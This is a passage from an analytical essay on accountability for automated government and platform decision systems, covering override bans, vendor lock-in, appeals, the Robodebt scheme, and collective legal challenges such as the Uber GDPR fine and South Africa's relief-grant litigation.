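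An opposition bill to restore the override passed the Senate but then stalled, according to Aged Care Insite. Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026) reports that in late November a parliamentary committee also recommended that clinicians be able to override the algorithms.

Sterz and colleagues' conditions require both knowledge and causal power, but here they belong to different people. The assessor has met the applicant and may know that she is getting worse every week, but cannot change her level. The department and the government can change the algorithm, but they learn about individual applicants mostly through complaints. Tracing is also doubtful. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* accuses the department of forbidding assessors to correct the tool's mistakes and then holding them responsible for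 those mistakes. The article is openly hostile to the department, but if the accusation is fair, the assessors are in Elish's moral crumple zone.

### The case for forbidding overrides

The department's argument for consistency deserves more serious consideration than it got in the political dispute. If assessors can raise a level, an applicant's funding depends partly on which assessor visits her. Public money for care is limited, so a higher level for one person may mean a longer wait for another, who may have no articulate relative to argue for her. Fixed rules also protect applicants from the prejudices of officials like those who once awarded Dutch student grants, and that protection is still worth keeping when a computer applies the rules.

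A ban also protects the assessor, because it leaves families no reason to pressure her. She may be sitting in the family's living room when she tells them that their father seems to qualify for level 3. If she could change it to level 4, some families would plead with her and a few would threaten her.

But an assessor who is banned from overriding the algorithm still has discretion, because she chooses how to record the answers. If she is convinced that a man needs level 4, she can describe his balance as somewhat worse than it is. Pressure from his family then influences her answers instead, which does more damage. An open override would have recorded her disagreement with the algorithm, whereas an inaccurate answer makes the algorithm appear right, and anyone who later uses the data to improve it will learn from false information.

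Two people can also give identical answers today but have different needs, because one has a stable condition and the other has motor neurone disease. The tool repeatedly failed to recognise urgency in such cases, and on 3 June 2026, seven months after the launch, the government announced a separate priority pathway for the disease. Changing the rule was probably the best remedy, since it treats everyone with the disease alike. But it came very late for someone whose condition may worsen greatly within seven months, and an override could have helped her on the day of the assessment.

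A limited override could preserve most of what the ban protects. The Ombudsman proposes giving the power to delegates, so the decision-maker need not be the person who met with the family. The department could require a clinical reason for each override that the questionnaire fails to capture, publish how often each assessment organisation's cases lead to overrides, and treat a cluster of similar reasons as evidence that the algorithm needs changing. This arrangement would cost money and allow some inconsistency.

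It is unclear whether a limited override would make the levels more accurate. Green's evidence suggests that people often override good predictions for bad reasons. An evaluator could test this on a random sample of applicants by comparing the algorithm's level, and the level an assessor would have chosen, with the judgment of an independent clinical panel that had seen neither. Without such a comparison, a total ban on overrides is hard to defend, because the department has not shown that the algorithm's errors matter less than the assessors' would.

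### Contracts, trade secrets and dependence

The Australian government can rewrite its own algorithm, but a deployer that buys software from a vendor may have the legal authority to change a rule without having access to the code. It may not even be able to correct an individual decision.

The school district in Houston, Texas, rated its teachers with software from the SAS Institute, which treated its calculations as trade secrets. The district could dismiss teachers partly on the basis of their scores, but according to the federal court's 2017 ruling in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*, it could not verify them. It also had no practical way to correct a single score, because fixing a mistake in one teacher's data meant paying for a new analysis of the entire district, which might change every other teacher's score.

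Many public bodies never ask for the information they would need to control their automated systems, so secrecy is only part of the problem. *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (Brauneis and Goodman, 2018) reports on 42 public-records requests about six predictive programs, sent to authorities in 23 American states. Hardly any authority could supply both the rules of its program and an account of how the developers had arrived at them. Some vendors had claimed confidentiality, but some authorities had never insisted on disclosure, and others had no adequate records to disclose.

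A contract can therefore determine how much control a deployer has before anyone applies. Suppose the invented agency's vendor releases new versions twice a year and charges for every change. If the agency discovers the tax-record error just after a release, it will wait six months for a fix and make about 750 more wrong refusals, even if it pays at once. The agency had the most leverage before it signed, although that was also when it knew least about what would go wrong. It could have bargained then for the right to change such settings itself, test the software on its own cases, keep usable records of every decision, and suspend the service without penalty.

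The agency becomes more dependent on the software over time. It lets its caseworkers go, because it justified the software's cost that way. Within a few years, the people who could decide a claim from the documents have retired, and other departments have begun to use the software's results for housing or school meals. By then the agency would need many months to replace the software, and the vendor knows this. A contractual right to terminate is then of little use, because the agency can't pay its claimants without the vendor.

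Contracting out the human work can also weaken control. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) puts the value of the five-year contracts for Australia's aged-care assessments at A$1.5 billion. The department controls the algorithm, but contractors' staff produce the answers it uses, and the department hadn't checked that all of these staff were qualified.

### Why public bodies have stopped systems

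Governments sometimes give up automated systems. *Automating Public Services: Learning from Cancelled Systems* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) examines 61 systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled, usually for more than one reason. Agencies often concluded that the system didn't work well enough to keep, and many also faced lawsuits, critical press coverage or opposition from community groups.

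*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 cases in which organisations abandoned an algorithm because of actual or potential harm. It describes a sequence that campaigns tend to follow, often more than once. Somebody discovers a harm, works out its cause and publicises it. The critics and the organisation then argue, and the organisation decides what to do and finally stops using the algorithm.

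Both studies cover only systems that organisations paused or abandoned, so they can't show how often similar complaints about other systems had no effect, or whether a lawsuit makes cancellation more likely. Both would also miss a system that harmed people without attracting the attention of a journalist or a lawyer.

They still suggest that a deployer's own power to stop a system is a weak safeguard if nobody outside can make it consider using it. The official who would have to suspend the system is often the one who bought it, and suspending it would mean admitting that it had been harming people. The invented agency could make the choice less personal by fixing a trigger in advance. For example, it could commit to holding back refusals whenever an independent check of a random sample of refusals found more than 5 per cent wrong. Its present error rate is 10 per cent, so it would have to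 act immediately.

A suspension would protect next month's claimants. It would not pay anything to the people whom the agency had already refused.

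## Correction of errors and redress for those harmed

An agency that has wrongly refused a claim may have to correct the decision, the record and the rule, and compensate the claimant. Suppose it refused a woman's claim because her file contained the wages of somebody with the same name. It corrects the decision by granting her claim and paying what she should have received since she applied. It corrects the record by removing the other person's wages from her file. Otherwise, the software may well refuse her again next year.

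Compensation covers the losses caused by the missing benefit. If the agency owed the woman €500 a month for six months, it has to pay her €3,000 just to correct the decision. If she borrowed to pay her rent in the meantime, she is still worse off by the interest on the loan.

Correcting the rule changes how the software treats everyone. The woman's case may not require that, but the tax-record rule caused 1,500 of the wrong refusals and will cause more until somebody changes it. An agency can keep correcting individual decisions without changing the rule, as the Australian government did for years in its Robodebt scheme.

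### Two definitions of contestability

People usually have to dispute a decision before anyone corrects it, and scholars disagree about how broadly to define "contestability". In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) define it narrowly, as giving a person information they can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. They use "revoked" as shorthand for several remedies, including a review or a rerun. The definition covers one past decision about one person. It excludes advice on how to get a better result next time, which they call recourse, and justification of the system as a whole.

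*Contestable Camera Cars* (2023) quotes a broader definition of contestable AI from Alfrink and colleagues. Such a system is "open and responsive to human intervention" throughout its lifecycle and creates a procedural relationship between the people it decides about and the people who control it. Under this definition, claimants could object to the tax-record rule while programmers were still writing it.

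Huang and Grote prefer the narrow definition because the two tasks need different information. An expert checking whether the software is reliable across 100,000 claims needs test results. Those would be useless to the woman with the wrong wages in her file, who needs the name of the employer that reported them. This is a good reason to design the two kinds of disclosure separately, but it doesn't show that claimants need only one of them. An agency could explain perfectly to each of the 1,500 people why she was refused and never let anyone question the rule. The narrow definition also covers only information, and Huang and Grote acknowledge that a person's ability to use it depends on such things as legal protections.

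The broad definition also has a weakness, since an agency might claim to meet it by consulting a few charities before launch. Alfrink and colleagues list five system features and six development practices that contribute to contestability, but *Contestable Camera Cars* notes that nobody has validated this framework and that it lacks examples practitioners could follow.

Huang and Grote also separate the evidence a person needs to start a review from the evidence she needs to win it. To start one, they require only a serious possibility of error. The woman can say that she has never worked for the employer in her file, but she can hardly prove it. Under the lower standard, her statement is enough to make someone call the employer. If the agency demands proof before it starts a review, she will not get one.

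### An appeal from notice to remedy

An appeal begins with a notice, which has to reach the person refused and state that she can challenge the refusal, how, and by when. The notice fails if the agency sends it to an old address or leaves it in an online inbox she no longer opens. She may then miss the deadline for an appeal she didn't know she could make.

The claimant also needs reasons that tell her what went wrong. "Your income is too high" doesn't do this. A counterfactual explanation, such as "we would have granted your claim if you had earned €300 less", is hardly better, because it assumes the wages on file are correct. Huang and Grote find such explanations an inefficient way to detect errors in data.

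Explanations of what would have changed a decision can help reveal discrimination, if the person gets the right one. Huang and Grote imagine an applicant called Kenji, whom an employer's software rejects. It would have accepted him if he had one more year of experience, and it would also have accepted him if he were white. Only the second fact gives him grounds to complain, and an employer that can choose which to disclose will choose the first. A law could require employers to disclose both, but the number of explanations grows quickly with the number of characteristics. To rule out discrimination by race, by sex and by the two combined, the employer has to check three changes. With ten yes-or-no characteristics, there are 2¹⁰ − 1, or 1,023, combinations to check. Huang and Grote suggest letting people ask the software a limited number of their own "what if" questions.

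Access to the evidence would help the woman more, because she would know what the mistake was once she saw the employer's name. But she cannot identify it if the agency withholds the file or sends her forty pages of codes that only its staff can read.

A fair rule on the burden of proof requires each side to prove what it can reasonably find out. The agency can demand wage records from an employer, whereas the woman would be asking a company that has never heard of her. It makes sense to let her raise a serious doubt and then require the agency to establish the facts. But the agency can't prove everything, since the claimant may be the only one who knows about cash earnings or a partner who has moved in.

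The reviewer should be independent of the office that refused the claim and free to decide it afresh. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) describes how Australian tribunals do this. A tribunal "stands in the shoes" of the original decision-maker, can consider evidence the agency never had, and makes a new decision. A court usually checks only whether the decision was lawful, and sends the case back if it wasn't. An internal reviewer who can check only whether the software applied its rule has even less freedom.

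Even a good decision can come too late. From July 2023 to May 2024, Australian tribunal cases about Services Australia, which pays benefits, took a median of 16 weeks from application to resolution, and cases about the immigration department took a median of 127 weeks. If the dispute is over a debt, the agency can wait for its money, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Services Australia generally stop recovering a debt while someone is disputing it. But a claimant who was refused benefits may have no income while she waits. She would need interim payments, which the agency might never get back if she lost.

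Article 11 of the EU's Platform Work Directive sets a much shorter deadline. A platform worker can request a review of a decision, such as the closure of her account, and the platform must give her a substantiated written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks or, where correction is impossible, offer adequate compensation. As under Article 10, it must also take steps to avoid such decisions in future. On paper, Article 11 therefore covers the decision, the rule behind it and compensation.

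Article 11 leaves unclear whether a platform that corrects a wrong decision must also compensate the worker for losses in the meantime. Suppose a platform wrongly closes a driver's account and reopens it 12 days later. If she normally earns €100 a day, she has lost €1,200. The platform can argue that it owes her nothing more under Article 11 because it has corrected the decision. She can argue that correction was partly impossible because nobody can give her those 12 days back. Until a court settles the point, she may have to rely on her country's ordinary law of damages. A two-week deadline for a substantiated reply also helps her little if the reply merely defends the original decision.

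### How many errors an appeal system corrects

Suppose the invented agency has a decent appeal procedure and has wrongly refused 2,000 people. If 10 per cent of them (200 people) appeal and 60 per cent of those win, the agency corrects 120 errors and leaves 1,880 uncorrected.

The number of corrections is N × a × w, where N is the number of people wrongly refused, a is the share of them who appeal and w is the share of those appeals that succeed. If 200 of these people appeal and 60 per cent win, the tribunal corrects 120 errors. A flawless tribunal would correct all 200, but the existing one would correct 240 if twice as many people appealed. With so few appeals, the agency would gain more by writing clearer letters than by hiring better judges.

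The agency could use the same figures to appear more accurate than it is. If no one it rightly refused wins an appeal, it can report that appeals overturned only 0.12 per cent of its 100,000 decisions, although its true error rate is 2 per cent, nearly 17 times as high. As with the reviews of Australia's aged-care tool, the results of appeals don't measure the error rate.

### How Robodebt calculated debts

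Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover supposed overpayments from current and former benefit recipients. It began with pilots in 2015 and used averaged income to raise debts until November 2019. A royal commission under Catherine Holmes investigated the scheme and reported in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces the commission's overview.

The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, had long compared the incomes people declared with tax office data and used the differences to pick about 20,000 files a year for an officer to examine. The officer contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required the employer to provide details. Robodebt was meant to handle 866,857 possible overpayments from three past financial years, with as little staff involvement as possible.

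An Australian recipient's benefit depended on what she earned each fortnight, but the tax office had only a total for a longer period, often the whole financial year. The software divided that total evenly among the fortnights. In a simplified, invented example, a student works for 13 fortnights, earns A$1,000 in each, and claims nothing. In each of the other 13 fortnights, she earns nothing and receives a benefit of A$600. The rules let her earn A$200 a fortnight without losing any benefit, then reduce it by 50 cents for every further dollar. Because she has no earnings in the fortnights when she receives the benefit, she is entitled to all of it.

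1. Her earnings for the year are 13 × A$1,000, or A$13,000.
2. Spread over 26 fortnights, they come to A$500 each.
3. The software therefore assumes that in each fortnight on benefit she earned A$300 over the limit, and that the department overpaid her by A$150.
4. Over 13 fortnights, the supposed debt is 13 × A$150, or A$1,950.
5. A 10 per cent penalty, which the department called a recovery fee, brings it to A$2,145.

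The calculation would have been correct if her employer had reported the exact dates of the job, but employers only had to specify the financial year. Her case was not unusual. Peter Whiteford analysed the government's data for the royal commission and found that almost nobody with earnings had a completely stable income, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*. In an article for Austaxpolicy, he singles out students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

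### The reversed burden of proof

Previously, the department had to investigate before it claimed that someone owed money. Under Robodebt, it gave people an income figure and a period and left them to disprove the debt. They might have to account for earnings from five years earlier, although the department's website had advised them to keep payslips for only six months. Some former employers had gone out of business. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

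The department wrote to former recipients at the addresses it had on file, which were often out of date, and applied averaging when it heard nothing. Many people never responded, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent made contact. The department also averaged the earnings of people who logged on and truthfully confirmed their annual total, without warning them that it would do so and charge them on that basis. By 27 January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those who had been through the online system. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so people who wanted to appeal could hardly tell what to dispute.

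### Warnings and lost cases

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be lawful. The proposal that went to cabinet in March 2015 didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change.

Staff objected once the debt notices started going out. In January 2017 Kathryn Campbell, the head of the Department of Human Services, assured employees by email that the department had not changed how it calculated debts. Taylor, a front-line worker, replied that Campbell had been "misled", The Canberra Times reports. Another former employee, Baker, testified that whenever staff raised concerns, managers told them the system was working as intended, according to The QLDR's *‘Bizarre’ debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees*. Also that January,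 a whistleblower said that officers were not allowed to check the automated results against evidence people had already supplied, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman began investigating the scheme in 2017 and asked about the legal advice. The Department of Social Services first sent him only a new opinion that supported averaging. When he pressed for earlier advice, it sent the 2014 opinion but falsely said the scheme had since changed to meet the lawyers' concerns. In April 2017 he reported that the system calculated debts accurately from the available information. Although officials had misled him, ministers then used his report to defend the scheme against critics.

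People who appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal often won. In March 2017 tribunal member Terry Carney, a law professor, ruled that the department could not use averaging alone to establish a debt. He ruled against the scheme in four more cases that year. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that in 431 cases the tribunal was not satisfied that debts based on averaging were accurate. A minister gave the figure as 424 in parliament, according to the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. The tribunal accepted averaging in another 114 cases, but the royal commission found that those decisions had not considered the relevant law.

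The department obeyed each ruling in that person's case but kept using averaging on others. It could have appealed rulings it thought were wrong to the tribunal's higher level, where decisions were public. It didn't appeal Carney's rulings or the similar ones that followed, and the first-level decisions stayed unpublished. A recipient who came to the tribunal in 2018 had no easy way to learn that hundreds of others had made the same argument and won.

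The department did much the same in 2019, when a woman named Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court. Government lawyers advised that averaging couldn't establish what she had earned. The department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on the method. It also agreed to ask the Solicitor-General, who advised in September that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence of steady earnings. The government then settled a second case, *Amato*, and accepted a court declaration to that effect. In November, it announced that it would no longer raise debts on averaged income alone.

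In both the tribunal and the court, correcting a decision helped the department keep its averaging rule. Each person who won was no longer a threat to the scheme, and cancelling a few hundred debts cost far less than abandoning the rule.

### Repayments, settlements and findings against officials

In 2020 the government announced that it would refund or cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of roughly A$1,960 each, and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

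That corrected the decisions but did not compensate anyone for years of worry or for dealings with debt collectors. Some compensation came through a class action, a lawsuit on behalf of everyone affected. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, a first settlement led to payments of about A$112 million in 2022. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a new one, which adds A$475 million, or A$548.5 million with legal and other costs. AAP's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* puts the government's total bill for Robodebt at more than A$2.4 billion. The royal commission also knew of several people who had died by suicide after the department claimed that they owed money, a harm that no payment can put right.

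Officials have faced fewer consequences. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Executive summary* reports that 12 current and former public servants breached the code of conduct 97 times between them. Only the four still in the public service received sanctions, which ranged from reprimands and fines to demotions. SBS reports that the inquiry named two of the twelve, Campbell and her successor Renée Leon.

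The royal commission had also referred six people to the anti-corruption body. In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials preparing the 2015 cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The report found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Campbell and the former social services minister Scott Morrison.

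The commission referred neither Withnell nor Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions they had made to the investigation were inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak. In Bovens's terms, the forum got its explanation and passed judgment, but it could not use what it had learned to secure a criminal penalty. The damage to reputations was also a consequence, but it came nine years or more after the conduct.

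### Whether generous appeal rights are worth their cost

Critics of generous appeal rights say that appeals are slow and expensive and mostly help the better-off. The invented agency's figures partly support the point about expense. Suppose that 10 per cent of the 18,000 people it rightly refused also appeal, since they can't know that the refusal was right. The agency then has 2,000 appeals to decide at three hours each, so it spends 6,000 hours to correct 120 errors, or 50 hours per error. Careful review before the letters went out would have taken about five hours per error at best.

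This argument supports finding errors earlier, but it is a weak reason to abolish appeals. Initial reviewers will still miss some errors, and they may share the agency's misreading of the law, as Robodebt's defenders did. An outside tribunal was among the first bodies to identify what was wrong with averaging. If the department had acted on Carney's first ruling, it would have spared people more than two years of unlawful debts and avoided some of the refunds. Few agencies include such savings when they calculate the cost of an appeal.

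The claim about the better-off is plausible but harder to establish. The Commonwealth Ombudsman acknowledges that people may lack the resources, capacity or knowledge to seek review. Some parts of the tribunal charge fees of between A$1,121 and A$3,496, although appeals about benefits are free. The royal commission observed that a recipient needed confidence to appeal and had to understand documents that were close to incomprehensible. These barriers give reason to expect a skew towards the better-off, but they don't show how large it is. Among people on low incomes, good schooling or a patient relative may help more than money.

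Removing appeals would not help the people who don't use them, even if the skew in who appeals is large. Free appeals, legal help and a rule letting claimants start a review by phone would reduce the skew. These measures would also increase the number of appeals, including hopeless ones, so the agency would have to pay for more reviewers.

### Searching for similar cases

A better reply to the critics is that one successful appeal should help people who never appealed. Suppose the 200 appeals are spread evenly across the agency's errors. Then 150 concern the tax-record rule and 50 concern facts specific to one claimant, with 90 of the 120 successes in the first group and 30 in the second. After the first few tax-record cases, the agency could search its files for other refusals based on the tax record. Suppose it finds 5,000 more, including the remaining 1,410 wrong ones. Checking the payslips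 at half an hour per case would take 2,500 hours, or less than two hours for each error found.

The agency would then have corrected all 1,500 tax-record errors and 30 others, leaving 470 of the original 2,000. The agency will not find those 470 by searching for a shared cause, so correcting them still depends on appeals and careful reviewers.

Robodebt suggests that such searches are feasible, since the government's 2020 remedy covered everyone with a debt based on averaging, whether or not they had appealed. For compensation, however, the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) required group members to register by 6 March 2026 or lose their entitlement. People who had lost out by missing or ignoring the original letters could therefore lose out again in the same way.

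A search exposes claimants to the same risk as an appeal does, because the reopened files will also reveal overpayments. Here too, the agency could promise to use what it finds only in claimants' favour, at least where the overpayment was its own mistake.

The greater difficulty is that the deployer decides which cases count as similar and whether the tribunal was right. The Ombudsman examined how four Australian agencies used tribunal decisions after Robodebt, and found that none had a public, agency-wide approach to learning from them. Some treated appeals as a matter for in-house lawyers, and agencies learned especially little from cases they had settled. He recommended that agencies give senior managers quarterly reports on trends in tribunal outcomes, including settlements. Such reports would have made it harder for officials to claim that they were unaware of several hundred tribunal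 losses.

A tribunal's decision may not force a department to change how it handles other people's cases. In August 2024, a tribunal cast doubt on how the Department of Social Services was recalculating debts that involved dividing up income. In October the department announced that it would review those debts using its own interpretation of the law, not the tribunal's. The department may have had the better legal argument, but the people with the debts would have to find someone willing to test it. People who have won their own cases and got their money back have little reason to keep arguing about other people's debts.

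## Collective challenge to rules and systems

A group that brings a collective challenge can keep disputing a rule even after the agency has repaid one of its members. At the invented benefits agency, appeals correct 120 of the 2,000 wrong refusals. A successful challenge to the tax-record rule would concern all 1,500 people the agency wrongly refused because of that rule. Even if the agency could trace and pay only 1,200 of them, that would be ten times the number who win appeals, and the rule would no longer apply to next year's claimants.

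The other 500 would gain nothing, because their refusals have no common cause. A collective challenge that goes wrong can also do more damage than an appeal. If a court misunderstands a sound rule and strikes it down, the agency may decide thousands of claims badly.

### Wrongs that a single case can't show

Suppose a platform has 1,000 drivers who were born abroad and 1,000 who were not, and both groups drive equally well. Its software deactivates 40 of the foreign-born drivers and 20 of the others. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in a hundred times, but a deactivated driver sees only her own case. If ten drivers from each group compared their experiences, they would probably find no deactivations at all.

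Even complete figures would not be enough for a driver who appeals alone. About 20 of the 40 foreign-born drivers who lost their accounts would have kept them if the software had treated them like the other drivers, but nobody can tell which 20, so she can't show that she is one of them. But the foreign-born drivers can show together that the platform treats them worse.

Other wrongs are easy to see but too small to litigate individually. Suppose faulty fraud detection suspends 10,000 drivers for half a day and costs each €50. No driver would pay a lawyer €2,000 to recover that, so the platform can keep the faulty rule at almost no expense. But together the drivers have lost €500,000, so a joint case costing €100,000 would be worth bringing.

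An individual appeal is also the wrong place to dispute a rule that the software applied correctly, since the reviewer will confirm the refusal. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, argue that introducing a predictive system into a public programme amounts to a change of policy. They want evaluators to study its effects on decisions and people's lives as well as the accuracy of its predictions. People cannot question that policy through an appeal that considers only whether the software handled one file properly.

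Courts have traditionally reserved standing, the legal right to bring a case, for people who have suffered a loss themselves, partly to stay out of general political arguments. That concern is weaker when a deployer has already applied a definite rule to thousands of people. A court could grant standing to an organisation that identifies the rule and some of the people it has harmed, even if the organisation itself has lost no money.

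### Who can start a challenge and what they can obtain

Data requests are often the easiest way to begin a collective challenge. Under the GDPR, anyone can ask a company or agency for the data it holds about them, and it has one month to reply, or up to three if the request is complex. One driver's file reveals little about the rule applied to that driver, but if 200 drivers request the same data and pool the answers, they can look for patterns.

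The GDPR also lets people authorise a non-profit organisation to complain to a regulator for them. The regulator can then demand documents that the drivers could not get themselves. But the drivers lose control of the case, because the regulator decides what to investigate and when to finish.

Members of the affected group can bring a class action, as they did over Robodebt. In public-interest litigation, an organisation asks a court to rule on an issue that affects many people, whether or not they are its members. People more often bring class actions to get compensation, while public-interest litigation is usually meant to change the rule, although in some countries a court may order either.

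Unions and works councils, which are elected bodies that represent a company's employees, can sometimes intervene before a system starts. A German employer can't introduce technology that monitors employees' conduct or performance until the works council agrees or a conciliation committee decides the matter. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which most EU countries have yet to put into national law, requires platforms to consult workers' representatives before they introduce automated systems or change them substantially. Platforms must also give workers a private way to contact one another, which matters because drivers have no shared workplace where they can meet. Benefit claimants have no works council to represent them when an agency introduces an automated system.

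| Route | Who may start it | What it can obtain | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organised data requests | Each person, often with an organisation's help | Evidence, but no remedy | One to three months for a reply |
| Association's complaint to a regulator | A non-profit that affected people have authorised | An investigation, an order to stop, a fine | Often several years |
| Class action | One or more members of the affected group | Compensation, and sometimes a change to the rule | Several years, though a court may grant interim protection |
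| Public-interest litigation | An organisation, where national law allows it | A ruling that the rule is invalid, or an order to replace it | A year or more to a first judgment, then appeals |
| Union or works council consultation | Employees' representatives, or the employer if the law requires it to consult | Information and changes before launch, and in some countries a veto | Weeks or months |

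A group challenging an automated system can usually combine several routes. It may need data requests to discover a pattern in the system's decisions, a regulator to stop the practice and a court to obtain compensation.

### The Uber drivers' complaint

French Uber drivers followed roughly that sequence. According to Reuters, the Swiss digital-rights group PersonalData.io helped them request data about the algorithmic decisions that affected their work. Then 171 drivers took complaints to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, which submitted them to the French data-protection regulator. The case passed to the Dutch regulator because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

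In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the findings, which concern 2018 to 2022. Uber's software automatically suspended drivers who were flagged for suspected fraud or had low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. The regulator found that this violated the GDPR's restriction on fully automated decisions and that Uber had told drivers too little about these decisions. It said Uber had since stopped the violations.

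Uber calls the fine disproportionate. It told Reuters that its policies include human review and a chance to dispute suspensions, and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations. It also says that few drivers were affected, with 126 deactivated in Europe over low ratings in 2021.

If a person did review every permanent deactivation, part of the regulator's decision is wrong, and a court can check this against Uber's records. The figure of 126 is a weaker defence because it covers only one year and leaves out temporary suspensions, and the regulator has not published the total number of drivers affected. Drivers also rarely litigate brief suspensions individually.

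The size of the fine also depends on more than the number of drivers. The GDPR caps such fines at 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, calculates that Uber's cap was about €1.78 billion, so the regulator imposed roughly 46 per cent of the maximum. The same group's complaint had already led to fines of €10 million and €290 million over how Uber handled drivers' data. It is unlikely that 171 separate appeals to Uber's support staff would have had a similar effect.

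The complaint led to a judgment against Uber and a fine, but the drivers receive none of the money because Dutch regulatory fines go to the state. By October 2026 Uber had appealed, and no court had made a final ruling. PersonalData.io is preparing a class action to seek compensation for drivers.

### South Africa's relief grant

South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults of working age who had lost their livelihoods in the pandemic. It now pays R370 a month, about US$23. From April 2022 people could apply only online. Software compared each application with government databases and checked with banks how much money had entered the applicant's account. If the databases and the bank's information conflicted, the bank's information took precedence.

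The legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that any deposit could count as income, even a loan or money the applicant was keeping for somebody else. If a woman's neighbour sent her R700 to buy medicine for him, the system could refuse her a grant for exceeding that month's limit of R624. She could appeal, but the regulations barred her from submitting evidence she had not given in her application, and the online form had no place for an explanation, so even a good tribunal would have had little evidence to consider.

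In July 2023, the Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, a group that organises working-class communities, sued on their own behalf and in the public interest. Their evidence included a 2021 report by university researchers and a Treasury team, which suggested that outdated employment data led the system to reject 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people. Rejected applicants could not have discovered this from their own files.

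In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled for the applicants in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*. Judge Leonard Twala (2025) accepted that a government may check who is entitled to public money, but held that its safeguards must be reasonable and must not serve to keep eligible people out. He found that the online-only process had an "ulterior purpose" and reduced the number of people who received the grant.

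Twala's order allowed applications at the grant agency's offices, limited "income" to regular payments, and let people bring new evidence to an appeal. It also invalidated the bank and database checks, the income limit and the amount of the grant. He left the new amounts to the government but gave it four months to produce a plan for raising them. The government had asked for about two years.

The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, describes the arguments. The Treasury's lawyer said that the High Court had told the government how to spend its money, and that this was a matter for the elected branches. The lawyer also said that expanding the grant could cost between R93 billion and R139 billion a year. A lawyer for the grant agency warned of "administrative paralysis" if people had to replace an automated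 process that handles about 15 million applicants. The judges asked why somebody too poor to buy a phone should have to apply online.

Parts of the ruling look safer than others. The government had conceded that appeals were too narrow, and a judge can let the woman explain the R700 without setting a budget. The amount of the grant is a much more political question, and estimates of the cost vary widely. allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026) gives a later Treasury estimate that the annual cost could rise from about R36 billion to R74 billion. The agency also has a point about administration. Without bank or database checks, the existing regulations leave it with applicants' own declarations and a questionnaire, so it would need another way to detect false claims.

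Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the appeal court had not ruled by 25 November 2026. About 8 million people were receiving the SRD grant under the rules the High Court had found unconstitutional.

### Disability budgets in Idaho

The US state of Idaho pays for the care of adults with developmental disabilities through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. A formula set each person's annual budget. When the state cut many of these budgets, several of the people affected sued in 2012, in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, with lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union's Idaho branch. The state at first treated the formula as a trade secret.

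The lawsuit first challenged the letters, which did not properly explain why a budget had fallen. A federal court temporarily blocked the cuts and later extended that protection to the whole class, about 4,000 people. An appeals court upheld the extension in 2015. In 2016 the trial court held that the formula itself was unconstitutional, because the state had built it on unreliable data and it produced arbitrary results.

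A person with a disability could have complained about her own letter without help. To show that the formula was unsound, however, the class needed the underlying data and experts to analyse it, which few families could have afforded just to contest one budget. In a 2017 settlement, Idaho agreed to develop a new method, but years later the parties were still arguing about how to carry out the settlement. The class was therefore protected from cuts fairly early but waited much longer for a sound way of setting budgets.

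### Rights that people can use and duties they can't

The Idaho class members could sue because the United States Constitution and federal Medicaid law gave them rights against the state. Many newer rules about AI give affected people no similar rights. In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) distinguish a duty an agency owes within its own chain of command from a right an affected person can invoke. The title uses Amartya Sen's terms for formal rules and institutions (*niti*) and for what they deliver to people (*nyaya*).

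Gaikwad and colleagues examined 49 documents on AI governance from 19 American states and interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council. North Carolina directs its agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but the same document states that it creates no enforceable right, so a claimant whom an agency fails to notify can't complain, although the agency's managers can. Rules that would let people challenge the state's AI systems and have errors corrected are still advisory. Gaikwad and colleagues call this "visibility-first governance" because the state can see its systems before residents can do anything about them.

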